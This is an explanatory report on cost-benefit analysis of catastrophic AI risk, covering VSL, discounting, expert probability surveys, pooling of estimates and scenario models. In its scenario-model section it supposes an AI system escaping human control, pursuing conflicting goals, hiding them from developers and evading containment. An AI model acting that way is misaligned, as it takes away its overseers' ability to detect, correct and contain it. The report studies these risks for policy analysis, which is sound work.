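# Reporting uncertainty and point estimates in cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk

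## What a cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk calculates

Cost-benefit analysis judges a public policy by adding up what its effects are worth, in money, to the people affected and subtracting what the policy costs. Governments use it routinely for road safety and pollution rules. A small group of economists and philosophers now apply it to the possibility that advanced AI will kill much or all of humanity. They ask how much money or output society should give up to make such a catastrophe less likely, which is called mitigation spending. Their answers vary widely. Gilson (2026) reports that when the Stanford economist Charles Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of them. Some of Jones's scenarios justify spending more than 20% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output.

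A policy passes a cost-benefit test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, even if some people lose by it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that passing means only that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and that policymakers have to consider the distribution of gains and losses separately.

### The parts of the calculation

An analyst first has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a much lower threshold, harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and reserves the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's long-term potential. The definition can greatly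 change the probability estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord, on whose estimates Shulman and Thornley rely, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 0.1%.

A probability of catastrophe must also be stated for a specific period. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) into a 17% risk of global catastrophe per century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the risk per decade, x, satisfies 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17%, so x is about 1.85%. They concede that the risk may not be constant, since the dangerous years for AI could be more than a decade away. Reporting only "17%" or "1.85%" would omit the period and the assumptions behind the figure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single extinction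 probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

The probability and the loss together give the expected loss, which is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

Expected loss = P(C) × E[L | C]

Here P(C) is the probability that catastrophe C happens within the period, and E[L | C] is the average loss if it does. The formula holds when the loss is zero without C; an analyst who also cares about smaller accidents must add their expected losses. For a policy that costs K today and lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, with a loss of L some t years away and a yearly discount rate of r, the sum becomes:

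Net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L ÷ (1 + r)^t − K

Only the reduction in probability enters the second formula, so a 0.5% risk that cheap measures can easily reduce may justify a lot of mitigation spending, while a 10% risk that no policy can reduce justifies none.

### The value of a statistical life

Deaths make up most of the loss in these analyses, which usually value them using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The EPA illustrates the VSL with 100,000 people who each say how much they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total to prevent an average of one death that year, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

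Researchers obtain such figures from surveys or from behavior, such as the extra pay workers get in dangerous jobs and purchases of smoke alarms. US agencies rely mainly on the wage studies. For 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). It raises the central value with expected real earnings, to $15.6 million by 2035. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for base year 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated March 2026). The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust to the year of each analysis.

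Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies a 1% risk of death by a $10 million value of a statistical life. This gives a willingness to pay (the most that people would give up to remove the risk) of $100,000 per person, or $141,000 with the higher value that HHS currently uses. Both amounts exceed annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but they buy protection for the rest of a life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones estimates that if the risk occurs once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income each year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how well the spending works, as Jones's full model does.

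Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by a large risk overstates what people would pay to remove that risk. EPA rules typically lower a person's risk of death by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the VSL prices changes of roughly that size. Removing a 1% risk all at once is a change ten times larger. Each further dollar matters more to people who have already given up a large part of their income, so the amount they would pay doesn't rise in proportion to the risk. This objection is weaker against actual policy proposals, which promise much smaller reductions.

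The dollar value assigned to a catastrophe can affect the result more than any refinement of the probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic loss from human extinction at $487–600 trillion. The upper figure comes from a method that values a life at $50,000, less than 1% of the lowest HHS value. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, which includes houses and factories but not the value of people's lives. Eight billion lives at the central HHS value would come to about $113 quadrillion, roughly two hundred times the Playbook's estimate. This figure is also flawed because it applies a value based on American incomes to the whole world.

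Government support for these "official values" is not fully settled. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL, citing weak evidence and the appearance of inflated benefits, and returned to the method that other agencies use. The EPA went further, deciding to stop calculating the money value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026). Resources for the Future, a research institute, replied in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had abandoned economic principles and its own guidelines.

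### Discounting

Safety spending costs money now and prevents losses later. Analysts reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, because the money could earn a return elsewhere and because people prefer to have good things sooner.

Shulman and Thornley's analysis shows the whole calculation at work. They propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and project that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They assume that the package lowers the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest DOT value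 at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that all the costs fall at the start and all the benefits at the end of the decade. Ten years of discounting at 7% leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. They also run the sum with inputs that they consider more reasonable:

| Input or result | Cautious version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
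| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit today | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | about $1.60 | about $20 |

The reduction in risk is the least certain number in the table, because no one has measured it. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. A reader who finds one in ten thousand more plausible will conclude that the package fails the test on the cautious inputs.

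US guidance on the discount rate has changed twice in three years. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance called for rates of 3% and 7%. Its November 2023 revision replaced them with 2% and gradually lower rates for distant effects, reaching 1.1% for the years 2164 to 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. A later executive order directed the office to reinstate the 2003 version, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the watchdog group EDGI. HHS now uses 3% and 7% again.

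The choice of discount rate makes a manageable difference over ten years. Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion, if received ten years from now, would be worth about $1.04 trillion today at 2% and $646 billion at 7%. Over a century, the choice of rate outweighs every other consideration. A benefit of $1 trillion a hundred years away is worth $138 billion today at 2% and little more than $1 billion at 7%. Analysts can largely avoid the dispute over the rate if they expect the danger within a decade or two, or if they count only people now alive, as Jones does in the main version of the model.

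Discounting also affects the price of a year of life, which some analyses use in place of the VSL. HHS divides $14.1 million by the discounted number of years a 40-year-old can expect to live. At a 3% rate, that number is 23.1, which gives $611,000 per year of life. At 7%, future years count for less, so the number falls to 13.7 and the price rises to $1.03 million. New estimates by the economist W. Kip Viscusi run from $600,000 to $800,000 at 3%, according to the abstract Solum posted in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026).

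### Point estimates, means and medians

A point estimate is a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as "a 1% risk". A range gives a low and a high value, like the HHS range for the VSL, but not how likely the values in between are. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible value. Its mean is the average of those values, each weighted by its probability, and its median is the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below.

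Cost-benefit analysis uses the mean loss, also called the expected loss. The mean is close to the median for most everyday quantities, but not for catastrophes. If there is a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion and a 99% chance of losing nothing, the median loss is zero and the mean is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The actual loss will be either zero or $10 trillion, so the mean is not a possible outcome. But the median is useless for deciding how much to spend, because it would still be zero if the chance of catastrophe were 40%.

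The probability itself is usually uncertain as well. Suppose that an analyst thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, and finds the two equally likely. The average risk is 1%, and with a loss of $10 trillion the expected loss is again $100 billion, so the doubt about the probability changes nothing. It does change the answer when the probability and the size of the loss go together. If the 0.1% risk comes with a $1 trillion loss and the 1.9% risk with a $19 trillion loss, the averages are still 1% and $10 trillion. The expected loss is now the average of $1 billion and $361 billion, or $181 billion. Multiplying two separate best guesses would miss almost half of it. (Losses with a heavy tail, where extreme outcomes stay fairly probable, pull the mean up further.)

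### Kinds of uncertainty

Someone who knew for certain that the risk was 1% would still not know whether the catastrophe would happen. The expected loss already accounts for this kind of uncertainty because it weights each outcome by its probability.

Uncertainty about the inputs is different, because research can in principle reduce it. Jones uses a baseline extinction risk of 1% but also lets it vary evenly between 0% and 2%, and lets the value of life vary between $5 million and $15 million. The choice of limits is itself a judgment. Jones calls the risk range relatively conservative, and its upper limit is well below the median estimate of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers he cites. He also tries a range that goes up to 10%.

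Varying a model's inputs does not address structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the form of the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) weighs the economic growth that AI could bring against the risk that it wipes out humanity. The paper's main model caps the well-being people can get from consumption at any one time. With this cap, a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to build the technology if the risk cannot be brought to zero. Without the cap, the gains from explosive growth can outweigh the expected loss. A better estimate of the probability of extinction would not show which version to use.

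An analyst can also overlook an event entirely. *Dark Speculation* (2025) separates whether catastrophic events occur from how much each one destroys, and points to the difficulty of anticipating every plausible pathway to extreme harm. Omitting a pathway amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss too low. Unforeseen safeguards would have the opposite effect, though nobody can say how large it would be. Uncertainty so great that no one can agree on or defend a probability distribution is called deep uncertainty.

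### Which catastrophes and which benefits count

The literature focuses on two kinds of AI catastrophe: deliberate misuse, such as someone using AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, and loss of human control to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Jones covers both with a single probability. Growiec and Prettner estimate the cost of an AI takeover only, and note that accidents and misuse would make the total risk greater. Smaller disasters are mostly left out. Shulman and Thornley exclude the benefit of preventing catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people, and say that they therefore undervalue preventive measures.

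How an analysis treats AI's benefits depends on the question it addresses. In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway and considers only how much to spend on making it safer, so he does not weigh AI's benefits against its risks. In a 2024 paper, he considers what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for 10% annual growth, and finds that relatively large risks could be acceptable if AI also reduced mortality.

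Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a more extreme result by counting only the years of life of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and medicine can hold the death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk of catastrophe. This holds for any x below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit on x would fall to one third. A 3% discount rate weakens the case for launching immediately, because most of the extra years are far in the future.

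The assumption behind such results also makes safety more valuable, so the results don't necessarily count against spending on it. If people stand to live 1,400 years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average life, compared with less than five months if they stand to live 40 years.

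## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from expert judgement

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so analysts cannot estimate P(C) by counting past cases and usually ask people instead. In a survey, a large group answers a set of questions once. In a forecasting tournament, a smaller group works on the questions for months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The estimate depends on who answers, how the organizers describe the event and the time period, and whether respondents assume that safety work continues.

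### The survey of AI researchers

In January 2024 headlines announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, describe the survey behind that figure. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% took part, 2,778 people in all, and most of them received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. The first version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives these results:

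| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could end or disempower humanity. Yet its median estimate is twice as high, perhaps because the mention of lost control brought a particular scenario to mind. Adding the 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either most respondents expect any such catastrophe to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

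Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part in the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is a good defense of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a modest surplus of very worried people could raise.

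The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which could involve very different losses. Grace concedes that the survey doesn't show how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was a small share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment could leave people alive and even prosperous. An analyst who multiplies the full 5% by the value of eight billion lives is therefore counting deaths that many respondents may not have had in mind.

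### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other threats such as nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-run events. The organizers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

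The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much. The ratio is larger for nearer dates. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists medians of 0.03% and 1.1% for 2050, a factor of 37, and 0.0001% and 0.02% for 2030, a factor of 200.

The expert figure is based on forecasts from few AI specialists. Grace and colleagues count 59 domain experts, who include specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. The interval for the superforecasters is 0.10% to 0.75%. These intervals describe how much each median might have differed if the organizers had sampled other similar people. They don't measure uncertainty about the true risk.

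Months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI risk for a longer exchange. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for near-term events that would change their minds. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best events they found would close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap.

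The concerned group and the skeptics were much closer on the probability of a broader event, in which AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group gave this 40% and the skeptics 30%. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon and how severe the harm would be, which is what matters for a cost-benefit analysis with a horizon of ten or twenty years.

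Expertise in AI may also not extend to AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

### Recent estimates and what they refer to

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes much higher figures given by individual researchers in 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because their periods and conditions differ. Even Hubinger's figure is further from the survey's 5% than it looks,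 since a constant risk of 10% per decade compounds to about 65% over a century.

The newest panel figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered in May and June 2026. The panel answers in repeated waves, which may help researchers to tell real changes of mind from noise, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. The Institute used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, so its medians can stand beside the older ones:

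| Who answered | AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Not specified | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Not specified | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Assuming rapid progress, the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are nearly the same as those the tournament's experts gave four years earlier. An analyst who needs one number must also estimate the probability of each scenario. With only these two scenarios, the weighted average for 2100 would be 6% if they were equally likely and 4% if rapid progress had a one-in-four chance.

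The threshold for harm makes an even greater difference. The same panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters evidently expect serious harm from AI, and they give low figures for catastrophe because they doubt the harm will be that large.

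Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used an intermediate threshold: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if no one adds new safeguards. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The percentages can't be added up because the risks overlap. They also don't belong in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, because Shulman and Thornley require 5 billion deaths for a catastrophe, 5,000 times the million used here.

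Unlike the others, the study collected a second set of answers, which assumed that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figure for dangerous capabilities then fell to 12%, and the one for misaligned AI by 8 points to 9%. These differences are only rough estimates of p₀ − p₁, the reduction in risk from a policy, because each expert could imagine a different package of measures and the study left out what the measures would cost and whether they would work.

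Grace and colleagues didn't tell respondents what to assume about policy, so respondents presumably allowed for whatever safety work they expected. Their answers may therefore be too low for p₀, the risk without the policy under study. If people answered 5% because they expect governments to act, an analyst who uses 5% as the risk of inaction will underestimate the benefit of acting. A 2026 survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard instead added the word "unimpeded" to the first of the three questions, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%. These respondents had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains more of the difference from Grace and colleagues' results than the added word does.

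Other estimates are lower. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to Growiec and Prettner. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey's first question. These models learn from human writing, quite possibly including these surveys, so their answers are weak evidence of anything beyond what people have written.

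### Eliciting a judgment step by step

After fixing the event, the period and the policy assumption, the organizers have to decide what form the answers should take. A single best guess hides how unsure a respondent is, so many procedures ask for quantiles, which are values below which a given share of the probability lies. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which the chance that machines could outperform humans at every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for a probability for each. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but the averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years for people who named years and after 34 years for people who named probabilities.

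A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so quantiles for its probability describe uncertainty about the estimate rather than a range of outcomes. If a respondent gives 5%, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%, the interval shows where they think a better-informed estimate would probably fall. Saeri and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having experts distribute 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The answers show how likely each expert thinks a catastrophe is, and how likely they think each lesser level of harm is.

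Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment by Karger's team, some college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction risks almost six orders of magnitude lower than others did. AI Impacts doubts that the survey's 5% reflects a similar effect. It argues that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, and that those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. Both points are fair, but neither shows what AI researchers would have answered in the other format.

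The next step is to test calibration. Organizers ask questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, then check whether events a person rates at 10% likely happen about one time in ten, or whether about 90% of the person's 90% intervals contain the true value. They can then give feedback or put more weight on the better performers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI risk assessments to use calibrated elicitation of this kind and to report uncertainty explicitly. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists without a forecasting record because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that the answers may be less well calibrated.

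In the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used, experts first answer alone and give reasons. The researchers then send everyone a chart of the answers with the reasons, without names so that nobody defers to a famous colleague, and the experts may revise their answers. The panel had two chances to revise, and 214 of the 272 members completed all three rounds. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a similar procedure cited in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), experts talk between a first and a second private estimate.

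Discussion clears up misread definitions and spreads information, but it has done little to settle disagreement about extreme outcomes. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts still differed sharply after three rounds over how much probability to put on the catastrophic level.

### Pooling the answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is 1%. The geometric mean is also 1%, since (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.01. The arithmetic mean is 11.1% ÷ 3 = 3.7%.

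The arithmetic mean suits an expected-loss calculation. An analyst who thinks that each expert is equally likely to have the right probability is in the same position as one who is torn between 0.1% and 1.9%, and should average. If some experts deserve more trust, the average becomes a weighted one, with weights w that add up to 1:

P(C) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Expected loss is proportional to P(C), so using 1% instead of 3.7% would cut it by almost three quarters. The effect is about as large with real data, since the median answer to the survey's first question is less than a third of the mean. Most of the tournament and panel figures above are medians, and a median alone isn't enough to calculate a mean.

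Defenders of the median point out that one careless or extreme answer can dominate a mean. If the third expert had said 50%, the arithmetic mean would have been 17% and the median would still have been 1%. This is a serious concern in a large survey, where nobody checks how much thought went into an answer of 90%. But the median is stable because it ignores how high the high answers are, and in a calculation about catastrophe those answers account for most of the expected loss.

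The argument for the geometric mean is that experts' estimates of rare events differ by factors, not by percentage points. If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, a thousand times lower, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 3.70% to 3.67%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.1%. However, a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other estimates.

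A refinement is to take the geometric mean of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which gives 1.03% in the example. An advantage of this method is that updating on new evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds of catastrophe, an equally weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 7.1% when pooling comes first and 6.8% when updating comes first. Supporters of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should change too, since the evidence favors the experts who thought catastrophe more likely. With the weights corrected, both orders give 7.1%.

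Whether to pool the experts' odds or take the arithmetic mean of their probabilities depends on why they disagree. If each has different evidence about the same question, pooling odds is reasonable. If they have seen the same evidence but hold rival views of how the world works, one of those views may be right, and the arithmetic mean fits better. The AI disputes look more like the second case, because the two camps exchanged arguments at length and still disagreed. The mean can be weighted unequally. An analyst who gives a weight of one tenth to the concerned group's 20% and nine tenths to the skeptics' 0.12% still gets 2.1%, more than 17 times the skeptics' figure.

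### Forecasts without a track record

Forecasters who are accurate on ordinary questions may not be accurate about an event that has never happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' estimate of 3% over the other.

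A record of 38 events is too short to distinguish reliably between probabilities of 1% and 0.1%. If the events are independent, the probability that none of them happens is 68% when each has a 1% chance and 96% when each has a 0.1% chance. Observing that none happened would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.4.

Critics conclude that the experts have no valid basis for their numbers, and those who collect the numbers concede much of this. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Grace and colleagues write that if small changes in wording greatly change the answers, even the pooled answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

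Grace replies that policy is a bet on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. Leaving catastrophe out because its probability is unknown effectively sets that probability at zero, as with an overlooked pathway, and zero is lower than even the skeptics' 0.12%. Likewise, a government that rejects a measure on cost-benefit grounds implies that the measure would reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than K ÷ L, its cost divided by the loss (ignoring discounting).

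This reply works against anyone who omits the risk and treats the resulting total as complete, but it doesn't show that 5% is a better number than 0.5%. It also doesn't answer critics who would rather use a decision rule that needs no probability. Grace claims fairly little for the survey. In Grace's view, it disproves the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and its rough estimates are a reason to do more dedicated analysis urgently, more than a reason to act on the exact numbers. One form of such analysis splits the path to catastrophe into steps, as scenario models and Bayesian networks do, so that experts can judge each step separately.

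## Estimating probabilities and losses from scenario models

A scenario model assigns a probability to each step on the path to a catastrophe and combines these probabilities with an estimate of the loss. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to do this on a large scale. Nuclear engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but AI systems have far more general abilities and operate in open-ended environments, so nobody can be sure that a list of their failures is close to complete.

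### A chain of four steps

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that humans catastrophically lose control of an AI system within ten years. The figures below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build a system able to escape human control | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 2. The system pursues goals that conflict with human control | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
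| 3. The developers fail to notice in time | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4. Attempts to contain the system fail | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| All four steps | 0.06% | 1% | 16% |

The last row comes from the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The rule holds only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. A system that has hidden its goals from its developers is probably good at evading containment too. An expert who pictures an average AI system might put the chance that containment fails at 10% instead of 40%, which would lower the result from 1% to 0.25%.

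The high estimate for each of the four steps is four times the low one, so the high estimate for the whole chain is 256 times the low one. The product reaches either extreme only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the product is narrower, roughly 0.25% to 4%. If a single mistake affects every step, such as misjudging how fast AI will improve, the range is the full 0.06% to 16%.

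Related errors also raise the average probability for the whole chain. Suppose that each true probability is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its best guess. If the errors are unrelated, the chain's average probability is still 1%. If the four true probabilities are always either all low or all high, the chain's probability is either 0.06% or 5.06%, and the average is about 2.6%. Multiplying the four best guesses would then understate the expected loss by more than half.

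The table covers only one path. If criminals could also cause the catastrophe by deliberately releasing such a system, with an independent probability of 0.5%, the total would be 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005), or about 1.5%. A model without the second path leaves out a third of the risk. An unnecessary step also makes the estimate too low. If the system could escape control even after its developers noticed the problem, step 3 wouldn't belong in the chain, and including it would cut the estimate to a quarter of its correct value.

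### Many small questions or one large one

An expert who gives a single number for the overall risk has to keep all these steps in mind at once. Smaller questions are usually easier to answer, and the answers show where experts disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that a detailed model shows which step a safety measure should target. In the example, better monitoring that halves the probability of step 3 would lower the path's total from 1% to 0.5%. This gives an analyst an estimate of p₀ − p₁, the reduction in risk from a policy, which a survey about overall risk doesn't provide. The criminals' path would be unaffected, so the total for both paths would fall only from 1.5% to 1%.

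Splitting an estimate into parts also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges whether a government's hackers can break into a network draws on knowledge of all the ways they might do it. A model that lists the ways will miss some. Experts answering narrow questions may also picture different mechanisms, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent scenario. Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

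Adding detail to a model also makes dependence between its inputs harder to handle. Five inputs form 10 pairs that may be correlated, and ten inputs form 45. Most current models assume no correlation. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Copulas, which Touzet and colleagues review among other tools, let an analyst impose a correlation without changing the individual probabilities, but someone still has to decide how strong it is.

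A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the SaferAI research group's version of this approach, guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modeling. The SaferAI team partly agreed, saying some experts had told them that the test task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. Nobody has compared the two approaches against real outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

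### SaferAI's method and its use on cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to attackers who use AI. Combining types of attacker, target and technique can give about 560 possible scenarios. The team kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and preferred attacks that are already common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. This choice leaves out entirely new kinds of attack. For each scenario, the model calculates:

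Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $200,000 of damage, they cause $20 million of damage a year on average. If AI raises all four factors by half, the average damage grows to about $101 million a year, roughly five times as much.

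The team started with baselines in which attackers gain nothing from AI. They based these on incident reports and other data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert review each one. To test whether such reviews catch errors, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

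The team next estimated how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts supposed that a particular task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, then estimated, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete one step of an attack. With answers for five tasks of increasing difficulty, an analyst can convert a system's benchmark score into an estimate of risk, even for systems that don't exist yet.

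The conversion relies on judgment because no data connect benchmark scores to damage. Neither benchmark tests how well a system deceives people, though phishing depends on deception.

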